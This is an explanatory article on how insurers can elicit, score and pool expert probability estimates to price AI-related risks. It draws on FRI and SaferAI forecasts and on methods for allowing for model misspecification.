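*Expert elicitation* is a formal procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate reactor risks. American insurers make similar judgements about terrorism because the federal government has for years required them to price hypothetical attacks (Carpenter 2026, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*). Carpenter wants the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

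Experts often know more about the steps that lead to a loss than about the loss itself, so an analyst may break the risk into parts. The nonprofit SaferAI does this for cyberattacks in which criminals use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies four estimates: the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. With invented numbers, 50 groups that each attack 20 times a year, succeed 1 percent of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success would cost victims $5 million a year. Someone who investigates ransomware may have good evidence about several of these numbers even if nobody has any about the total. The drawback is that errors also multiply, so if all four estimates are twice as high as they should be, the total is 16 times as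 high as it should be.

Elicitation may also work less well for AI than for reactors. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) pointed out that elicitation is slow and expensive, and that few people understand both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur.

### Running an elicitation

The facilitator starts by defining the quantity so precisely that nobody could later dispute the answer. "The chance that an AI agent causes this customer a loss of at least $100,000 in 2027" is much better than "the risk from AI agents", though someone still has to decide what counts as causing a loss. In SaferAI's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with the help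 of an AI model that could solve a given test problem. The experts wanted to know how good the victim's defences were, how long the group had, and whether the model could solve the problem every time or only once. Two of them misread the question, and the researchers had to drop their answers.

Even professional forecasters make mistakes when eliciting and reporting probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs large surveys about AI, once asked panelists to predict how other panelists would later judge the speed of AI progress, then reported the answers as if they were the panelists' own probabilities. FRI corrected the report after a reader objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

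Next, the experts practise on questions whose answers the facilitator knows. Most people give ranges that are too narrow, and seeing the right answer fall outside their ranges several times helps them notice.

The facilitator then asks for *quantiles*, values that the expert thinks the true answer has a given chance of falling below. For the number of claims from 1,000 new policies, an expert might give 2 as the 5 percent quantile, 10 as the median and 40 as the 95 percent quantile. This expert sees a 90 percent chance of between 2 and 40 claims. Many facilitators ask for the extremes first, so that the expert does not start from a best guess and set the extremes too close to it.

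A best guess alone is not enough for an insurer. People tend to report the value they think most likely, which for a rare loss is usually below the average. SaferAI's researchers use a formula for quantities that have a lowest and a highest possible value:

**average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6**

If an expert thinks 10 claims are most likely but anything from 1 to 100 is possible, the PERT formula gives an average of 23.5 claims, more than twice the best guess.

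Finally, the experts see each other's answers and reasons, discuss them, and give a second answer in private. This step catches simple mistakes. On the easiest problem in the pilot, one expert first answered 75 percent, while all the others answered between 25 and 35 percent. After the discussion, that expert moved to 30 percent.

Discussion can also make experts look more certain than they should. In the pilot, two groups received the same material and discussed it separately. Without AI, the malware had a 25 percent chance of working. The table gives the groups' estimates for a model that could solve the second problem.

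| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, four experts | 35 to 55 percent | 35 to 45 percent |
| Group B, three experts | 25.1 to 30 percent | 27 to 28 percent |
| Gap between the groups' averages | 16 points | 14 points |

The members of each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups barely shrank. Group A thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that real malware work was too messy for success at puzzles to matter much. Someone who had consulted only Group B would have concluded that experts nearly agreed.

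### Three protocols

Facilitators commonly use one of three procedures. Roger Cooke's *classical model* weights experts by how well they do on test questions. In Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley's *Sheffield method*, the group agrees on a single distribution. SaferAI used the third, the *IDEA protocol* (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate).

| | Classical model | Sheffield method | IDEA protocol |
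|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert gives | 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles | Plausible limits, median and quartiles | Lowest, highest and best guess, and confidence in the range |
| Purpose of discussion | Mainly to clarify the questions | To reach one shared distribution | To share evidence before a private second answer |
| Combination | Weighted by test scores | By agreement | Usually an equal-weight average |

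In the Sheffield method, the facilitator asks the experts what a reasonable outsider would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This makes agreement easier because the experts do not have to change their own minds, but the result depends on the facilitator's skill, and a persuasive expert can have too much influence. Combining the experts' distributions with equal weights avoids that problem but treats a careless expert the same as a careful one.

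In the IDEA protocol, experts choose a range and then say how confident they are in it, because people seem to be better at this than at giving a range for a fixed level of confidence. The analyst then rescales each range to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 1 percent, with a range of 0.5 to 4 percent and 60 percent confidence. To get a 90 percent range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 0.25 to 5.5 percent.

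### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In the classical model, each expert also answers some *calibration questions*, whose answers the facilitator knows and the expert doesn't. For a new kind of warehouse robot, one question might be how many injuries a regulator recorded last year for an older kind. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane describe two scores that combine to give each expert's weight.

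The *calibration score* measures whether the truth falls where the expert's probabilities imply. Over many questions, an accurate expert would see 5 percent of the true answers below the lowest quantile, 45 percent between that and the median, 45 percent between the median and the highest quantile, and 5 percent above it. If the actual shares are s₁ to s₄, the mismatch is:

**D = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)**

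The score is the probability that a perfectly accurate expert would have a D at least this large by chance. With N questions, the analyst finds it by looking up 2 × N × D in a standard table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The *information score* is higher for narrower ranges. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over all the plausible values, so an expert who spreads the probability evenly over a tenth of that range scores ln 10, or about 2.3. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, and it is zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off.

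The table compares two imaginary experts on ten questions. The information scores are assumptions.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the four ranges, lowest to highest | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.0045 |
| Share of the weight | 99.5 percent | 0.5 percent |

Expert B gave much narrower ranges, but the true value fell outside them six times in ten. One expert's calibration score can be hundreds of times another's, while information scores seldom differ by more than a few times, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. The method often gives nearly all the weight to one or two experts.

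### Are experts overconfident?

Most experts seem to be overconfident. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke looked at 33 professional studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015, and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. For the rest, the mismatch between their stated probabilities and the actual values was larger than luck would easily explain. The test doesn't measure overconfidence alone, since an expert with sensibly wide ranges who always guesses too high also fails it, but the result is a strong reason not to rely on any single expert's range.

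An insurer that uses overly narrow ranges will hold too little capital. It may also underestimate the expected loss, because cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers the average.

The same 33 studies provide the main evidence on whether to weight experts by performance. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when researchers tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. Because that test is too easy, Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, split the calibration questions, set the weights on one part and tested them on the other. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided would be about 1 in 1,000. The advantage was smaller than in the easy test, and the paper calls this drop an "out-of-sample penalty".

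Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found in a preprint that using the median of an equally weighted combination of the experts' distributions improved predictions by 29 percent compared with averaging the experts' medians. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 43 percent. Randomly scrambled panels did not reproduce the differences between experts found in the real panels, so some people do seem to be better at this than others. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote all of these papers, so more tests by outsiders would be useful. Still, 26 out of 33 is good evidence that the weights help on questions similar to the test questions.

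### When the event has never happened

Test questions on related subjects can show whether an expert's ranges are about the right width. An insurer of a new risk also needs to know whether the expert is right that something new has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, which test questions can't show.

Suppose one expert gives each of 20 rare events a 0.01 percent chance, another gives each a 1 percent chance, and none of them happens. The first expert thought this outcome nearly certain and the second thought it 82 percent likely, so it barely helps to choose between them, although prices based on their estimates would differ by a factor of a hundred. About 300 such events would have to pass without a loss before the second expert's estimate looked implausible.

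Short tests are also poor at detecting overconfidence on ordinary questions. An expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 70 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance of missing at most two of ten questions, which would not look alarming.

People who forecast well in one field may not do so in another. *Superforecasters* have excellent records on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. Choosing experts by their record on geopolitical questions would therefore have selected people who were among the least accurate about AI. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too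 optimistic.

For questions that nobody can check for decades, FRI has tried scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. People who do well on this also tend to do well on short-range questions, but it isn't clear that the link holds for long-range ones. An insurer would probably do best to use test questions to exclude people with clearly poor judgement, then weight the rest about equally. In the example above, if the expert who said 20 percent had Expert B's score and the other two had Expert A's, weighting by score would lower the combined chance from 7 percent to about 0.56 percent, so a dozen questions about something else would cut the price by more than nine-tenths.

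### Combining 0.01, 1 and 20 percent

*Arithmetic pooling* takes the plain average of the probabilities, which is 7.0 percent here. *Geometric pooling* multiplies the experts' odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and takes the cube root, since there are three experts. Their odds are about 0.0001, 0.0101 and 0.25, so the pooled odds are 0.0063 and the pooled chance is 0.63 percent.

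*Averaging quantiles* works on distributions instead of single probabilities, so in the running example of 1,000 policies, the insurer can apply it to the number of claims. The 1-in-200 survival constraint uses the 99.5 percent quantile. If each expert thinks the losses are independent, their quantiles are 1, 19 and about 233 claims, which average about 84. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Expected loss per policy | Claims the insurer must be able to pay |
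|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pooling | $7,003 | 228 |
| Averaging quantiles | $7,003 | 84 |
| Geometric pooling | $628 | 14 |
| Using only the middle expert | $1,000 | 19 |

The expected loss under arithmetic pooling is 11 times the figure under geometric pooling. Averaging quantiles always gives the same expected loss as arithmetic pooling, but it requires much less capital. If the three experts are equally likely to be right, an insurer that can pay only 84 claims will fail in about one year out of three, because it fails whenever the most pessimistic expert is right. (Frequency blending of catastrophe models is arithmetic pooling, and severity blending is averaging quantiles.)

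Averaging quantiles for a single policy also assigns probability to losses that none of the three experts thinks possible. They all agree that the loss will be either nothing or $100,000, but their averaged distribution has a 19 percent chance of a $33,333 loss and a 1 percent chance of a $66,667 loss.

One advantage of arithmetic pooling is that it stays consistent when the insurer divides a risk into parts. Suppose one expert gives fire a 1 percent chance and theft 9 percent, and another says the reverse, so both put the chance of either at 10 percent. Arithmetic pooling gives 5 percent for each, which adds up to 10. Geometric pooling gives about 3 percent for each, or 6 percent in total, even though both experts said 10.

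Geometric pooling gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after the insurer combines their views. Suppose the evidence is ten times as likely if a loss is coming as if it isn't. Geometric pooling then gives a 5.9 percent probability of loss in either order. Arithmetic pooling gives 27 percent if the experts update first and 43 percent if the insurer pools first.

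The arithmetic average also depends mostly on the highest estimate, while the geometric average is sensitive to very low ones. The expert who said 20 percent contributes about 6.7 of the arithmetic average's 7 percentage points. If the lowest estimate fell from 0.01 to 0.0001 percent, the arithmetic average would hardly move, but the geometric average would fall from 0.63 to 0.14 percent. If any expert says zero, the geometric average is zero.

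### Which method has done best?

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler argued for averaging quantiles in 2013. When each expert is well calibrated, the average of their probabilities is too spread out. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the difference with two bell curves, one centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the other centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With equal weights, averaging quantiles gives one bell curve centred on 2, with a standard deviation of 0.375. Averaging probabilities gives a distribution with two separate humps and an overall standard deviation of 1.08.

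Which result is better depends on why the experts differ. If each has seen part of the evidence, the truth may well lie between their estimates, which favors the first result. If they hold rival theories and one of them is wrong, 2 is the least likely value, and the two humps describe the situation correctly.

Later tests have not settled the question. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, reports a 2017 study by Busetti in which averaging quantiles beat both arithmetic and geometric pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases. But Cooke and colleagues warn against averaging quantiles, which they found increased prediction errors, especially with equal weights. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) recommends trying both on the available data and proposes a method that lies between them.

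An insurer of a new risk has no data for testing methods of pooling experts' forecasts. Most existing tests of these methods also concern quantities on which forecasters broadly agree, not rare events on which their estimates differ by a factor of 2,000. Arithmetic pooling is the best default for pricing because it gives the price that an ambiguity-neutral insurer needs if each expert is equally likely to be right. Geometric pooling makes more sense if all the experts have seen the same evidence and are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. An insurer that can't tell whether these conditions hold risks dangerously underpricing if it uses geometric pooling, which gives a lower probability than arithmetic pooling.

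Before choosing a formula, the insurer should ask the expert who said 20 percent why. If that expert has identified a specific way for the product to fail that the other two missed, no average is appropriate.

### Forecasts of catastrophe from AI

FRI's first large elicitation, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on particular dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The typical expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent and the typical superforecaster at 1 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The gap remained after months of discussion. In a later FRI project, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The worried group put the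 chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the answers depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work.

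In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also began publishing forecasts by AI models. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with reasons, and FRI takes the median of four models. The table combines the survey with the figures in FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
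|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Experts, no scenario given | 0.3 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| Four AI models | 0.47 percent | 6 percent | 12.3 percent |

The AI models also disagreed, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. One AI model had matched superforecasters on FRI's benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions in July 2026, but that does not prove that models are good at this kind of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that the next task is to learn how quickly the models' accuracy declines as questions become less ordinary.

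Reporting only the median leaves out much of the disagreement among experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. An insurer that asked only one randomly chosen panelist would therefore miss about half of the uncertainty.

### Forecasts of smaller harms

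No insurer could pay for the death of a tenth of humanity, so FRI's question about a smaller disaster is more useful for pricing. FRI asked its panel how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 1-in-4 chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a chance of roughly 15 percent by 2031. The experts most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure.

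A different panel gave higher figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts in that area spread their probability over five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. Assuming organisations and governments took no extra precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of being catastrophic by 2030.

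| Risk | Average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5 percent | 16.9 to 26.4 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 percent | 15.1 to 27.5 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0 percent | 12.1 to 24.8 |
| Competitive race between developers | 16.6 percent | 12.0 to 21.6 |
| False information | 12.8 percent | 8.9 to 18.1 |

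The intervals show uncertainty about the panel's average, so the individual experts' estimates were further apart than the intervals suggest. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the first two figures fell to about 12 percent, and every risk stayed at 5 percent or more.

Saeri and colleagues point out that their definition of catastrophe is much looser than FRI's, which explains the gap between 21.5 and 0.3 percent fairly well. It does not explain why their figure for one kind of risk is higher than the 15 percent that FRI's experts implied for any AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. That threshold is far lower than theirs on deaths and the same on money. The higher figure may be partly because only Saeri and colleagues counted intangible harms. They also reported averages where FRI reported medians, and a few very worried experts can raise an average a lot.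 In the example with three experts, the average is 7 percent and the median is 1 percent. An insurer would be misreading the survey by Saeri and colleagues if it treated a "10 percent chance of catastrophe" as the chance of a $100 billion claim.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

SaferAI's estimates are closer to what an insurer needs, because they attach probabilities and costs to particular kinds of attack. In its pilot, the researchers invited 20 experts, but only seven gave estimates for every problem, and excluding two who had misread the question left five. The resulting estimate was that the AI models of the time raised the chance of creating working malware from 25 percent to 30–35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest problems would raise it to 40–65 percent.

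The larger study covered nine types of attack. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. Each expert had to provide about 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters. To combine the estimates, the researchers repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew every number in the model from that expert's distributions, and calculated the yearly loss. This is arithmetic pooling of whole models. Its advantage is that it never mixes one expert's optimistic guess about damage with another's pessimistic guess about the number of attackers.

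The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. Few of them seemed to know when they were outliers. The correlation between how far an expert was from the group on a question and how wide a range they gave varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. The combined distribution of losses was so lopsided that its average was above its 75th percentile, so an insurer that priced from the middle of the distribution would charge far too little.

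For the other eight types of attack, SaferAI used only simulated experts, copies of an AI model given descriptions of five different specialists. On ransomware, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and the total increase in risk could be less than a tenth of what the humans estimated. In two of the nine types of attack, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the total harm. One cause was that they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, which removed the rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

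### Forecasts that have come due

The forecasts that people can now check are mostly about what AI can do, and most were too cautious. Company leaders were the main exception. According to Todd, anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

If FRI's panelists still underestimate the pace of progress, their forecasts that assume rapid progress may be a better guide to harm than their forecasts that assume no particular scenario. Faster progress does not necessarily bring more harm, though. Some panelists expected smaller accidents to lead governments to act before a catastrophe could happen.

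There has been little time to check forecasts of harm. The first useful check will probably be on cybercrime losses. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025. For 2026, the median expert on FRI's panel expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion, and in the rapid scenario the experts saw a 1-in-4 chance of at least $93 billion.

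## How should an expert distribution allow for the models being wrong?

An expert's distribution usually describes what could happen if the expert's model is right. To allow for the chance that the model is wrong, an insurer can average over several models and set aside some probability for causes of loss that none of them includes. No formula gives the amount to set aside, but the failures of earlier models are a rough guide. The price should show any extra charge for caution as a separate item.

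### Four layers of doubt

The table separates the doubts an insurer may have about the running example of 1,000 policies.

| Layer | What the insurer does not know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Which customers will have a loss | At a known 1 percent, 5 to 15 claims in about nine years out of ten |
| Parameters | The right value of a number in the model | The yearly chance may be 0.8 or 1.2 percent |
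| Disagreement between models | Which of the proposed explanations is right | Losses may come from separate mistakes by customers, or from one faulty update that affects them all |
| Every model wrong | Whether the right explanation is on the list at all | Losses may come from something nobody has thought of |

Selling more policies averages out the random variation in independent losses, and a longer claims record reduces uncertainty about a model's parameters. But the insurer can choose between models only if it has data for which they make different predictions, and even a long record may contain none.

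Economists have only recently begun to treat the last layer separately. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes the models that a decision maker is prepared to defend, because they reflect scientific theory or evidence, from all other probability distributions. A person who worries only about disagreement trusts that the right model is among the defended ones, while a person who worries about *misspecification* accepts that it may not be. The students in the experiment by Aydogan and colleagues gave up money to avoid each of these doubts, so the distinction affects real choices.

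### How much of the variance comes from the choice of model?

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, splits the variance across several models in the same way as for an unknown probability:

**total variance = average variance within the models + variance between the models' averages**

Suppose an insurer trusts two models equally. Model A puts the yearly chance of a claim at 0.8 percent, and the uncertainty in that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Model B puts it at 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

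| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Variance from chance | 7.9 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Variance from the uncertain parameter | 4.0 | 25.0 | 14.5 |
| Variance within the model | 11.9 | 44.6 | 28.3 |

The models' averages are each 6 claims from the overall average of 14, so the variance between them is 36. The total variance is about 64, and more than half of it comes from not knowing which model is right. The standard deviation is therefore about 8 claims, while an insurer that chose model A and ignored model B would use 3.5. The total variance doesn't include the possibility that both models are wrong.

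A model can fit past data well and still be wrong. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had to judge how its rubber seals would behave at a forecast temperature of 31°F. They had data from 23 launches, none colder than 53°F. A later analysis with one model put the chance that a seal would erode at 88 percent on average, with a 90 percent range of 50 to 100 percent. Draper repeated the analysis with six models. Five of them gave almost identical results at the temperatures of the earlier launches but quite different results at 31°F. The average was still 88 percent, but the range widened to 33 to 100 percent. The wider range did not change the conclusion that the launch was far too dangerous.

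In Draper's other example, the extra doubt could have changed decisions. In 1980 a group of 43 economists and energy experts forecast oil prices with ten models and 12 scenarios. Averaging the models under the main scenario gave a 1986 price of about $39 a barrel, with a 90 percent range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Governments and companies had invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

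Draper then included all 12 scenarios and each model's own forecasting error. The variance rose to 895, of which 354 came from the scenarios, 363 from the models and 178 from forecasting error. The 90 percent range became $20 to $92. This was a much better warning, but the actual price was still just below the 1st percentile of the distribution. Draper also had to choose the size of the forecasting errors and the scenario weights, because the group had not estimated them.

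### When the argument may be flawed

If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula for the chance that a reader should use, where the bar means "given that":

**P(loss) = P(loss | sound) × P(sound) + P(loss | flawed) × P(flawed)**

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. For an insurer that covers a $100 million loss, the expected loss rises from 10 cents to about $100.

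The result depends heavily on the chance of a loss if the argument is flawed, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. The table keeps the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Report's estimate | Chance of loss if the argument is flawed | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
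| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.009 in 100 |

In the first three rows, the report's own figure is almost no help in setting the price, while in the last row the correction is negligible. Flawed arguments therefore matter most when an insurer prices the remote layers of a risk, which reinsurers usually cover.

Ord and colleagues accept that when an estimate is moderate, a flaw could just as easily mean the true chance is lower as higher. But they argue that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Some chance of a flaw always remains, but a second independent argument can greatly reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000.

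Independent arguments are hard to find, however. Two modelling firms that use the same short storm record may make the same mistake. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* raises a similar worry about using AI models as simulated experts on AI risk, because the model making the estimate has the same architecture as the system it assesses.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in ten million. The formula is ordinary probability theory, so the dispute is over the numbers that go into it.

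### How often do models fail?

Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate roughly how often published arguments are flawed. A study of biomedical journals estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious errors must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction, so the chance of a flaw in a published argument is probably above 1 in 1,000.

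An analyst can do better by separating the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations:

**P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)**

If an insurer is 95 percent confident in the theory behind a new product's risk estimate, 80 percent in the model and 95 percent in the calculation, the chance of a flaw is about 28 percent. In 1954 American scientists understood the theory behind the Castle Bravo nuclear test, but their model left out the decay of one kind of lithium. The explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Long calculations are also prone to error. One safety analysis of a particle collider took about 30 steps to reach a yearly risk below two in a billion. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong.

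Current estimates of AI risk are vulnerable to model error. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the experts' ranges cover only their uncertainty within the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that many estimates are best read as lower bounds, because each covers only some of the ways AI could cause harm.

The same paper criticises models that treat the steps of an attack as independent. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the system is equally likely to have a 50 percent chance of success at every step or a 10 percent chance at every step. The average chance for each step is 30 percent, and multiplying the four averages as if the steps were independent gives a 0.8 percent chance that the attack succeeds. The correct figure is 3.1 percent, almost four times as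 high, so the total would be wrong even if every expert estimated the steps perfectly.

### One distribution for each model

One remedy is to ask each expert for a separate distribution under each model and for the chance that each model is right. The separate answers can show where experts disagree. Suppose two experts agree that the yearly chance of a loss is 0.1 percent if model 1 is right and 10 percent if model 2 is. The first expert gives model 2 a 10 percent chance of being right and the second gives it 50 percent, so their overall estimates are 1.09 and 5.05 percent. From the separate answers, an insurer can see that the experts disagree only about how likely model 2 is to be right, so it knows to look for evidence about that model. It might miss this if it saw only the overall estimates.

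The method takes a lot of the experts' time. With three models, each expert in SaferAI's ransomware study might have needed to give 150 best guesses instead of 50. Experts may also find it hard to give a sensible answer under a theory they think is false. The answers also don't cover causes that are missing from every model.

### Averaging the models

Bayesian model averaging gives each model a weight, multiplies that weight by the probability the model assigned to what happened, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends using several models of AI risk and cites weather forecasting, where this kind of averaging has produced well-calibrated forecasts. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but catastrophic AI risks have no outcomes to check, so the weights stay close to whatever the analyst first chose. An insurer can still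 be more confident when several models give similar answers, and can use their disagreements to find out which assumptions matter most.

Averaging can also make an insurer confident in a bad model, because it compares only the models on the list. Suppose the two models put the yearly chance of a claim at 0.2 and 1.8 percent, but the true chance is 6 percent. After a year with 60 claims from 1,000 customers, nearly all the weight goes to the second model, even though 60 claims would be almost impossible if that model were right. The insurer then expects 18 claims next year.

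*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) shows that averaging models can do worse than choosing one if the weights are poorly calibrated. In its example, two equally likely models predict opposite effects from the same action. Averaging them may lead to doing almost nothing, which causes a large loss whichever model is right. This danger comes from averaging the models' estimates of the effect before deciding, and an insurer can avoid it by calculating the cost of each possible action under every model, then averaging the costs.

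### Keeping probability for an unlisted cause

An insurer can also give some weight to a catch-all model for everything not on the list. If the insurer in the 60-claim example had given a one-in-a-million weight to the chance of a claim being something else, anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, the 60 claims would have moved nearly all the weight there. The new estimate would have been about 6.1 percent. Draper cites the rule that a possibility with no weight at the start can never gain any, however strong the evidence.

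When someone identifies a new cause, a model of it can take its weight from the catch-all. If two models have weights of 57 and 38 percent and the catch-all has 5, the new model might take 3 points from the catch-all and leave the other two models unchanged. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* proves that one such method, by Wenmackers and Romeijn, loses the usual guarantee that the weights will eventually settle on the true model. The paper also offers a version that keeps such a guarantee. Insurers of rare losses may never see enough claims for either version to help.

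A tiny weight on an unlisted cause is enough for learning from new data but not for pricing. The table shows the running example with different weights on a cause that would raise each customer's yearly chance of a claim from 1 to 10 percent. The insurer has no other business, and its capital costs 10 percent.

| Weight for the unlisted cause | Expected loss per policy | Claims the insurer must be able to pay | Price before expenses |
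|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 19 | $1,190 |
| 0.4 percent | $1,036 | 21 | $1,246 |
| 1 percent | $1,090 | 100 | $2,090 |
| 5 percent | $1,450 | 112 | $2,570 |

The price jumps as the weight on the unlisted cause rises from 0.4 to 1 percent, because the cause starts to affect the survival constraint at about half a percent. Above that point the exact weight matters much less, since raising it from 1 to 5 percent increases the price by only 23 percent. A weight below half a percent would be hard to defend for a new technology, because the rate of serious error in published research may be that high.

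### How much weight is reasonable?

The weight for "other" need not be arbitrary, though no calculation can give the chance of something nobody has imagined. Draper, by contrast, believes that choosing this weight is a problem with no solution.

An insurer can use its own record to set the weight it gives to causes of loss that its models omit. Suppose it finds the original risk assessments for 20 earlier products, and for 3 of them the largest loss came from a cause the assessment had not listed. A standard rule for small samples adds one case of each kind, which gives a weight of 4/22, or about 18 percent. The sizes of those three losses are also some guide to how heavy the tail should be. Draper suggests a similar method for forecasts, in which the analyst picks past dates, makes forecasts as if each were the present, and adjusts the weights until the forecasts are well calibrated. With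 both methods, old products may be a poor guide to a new one.

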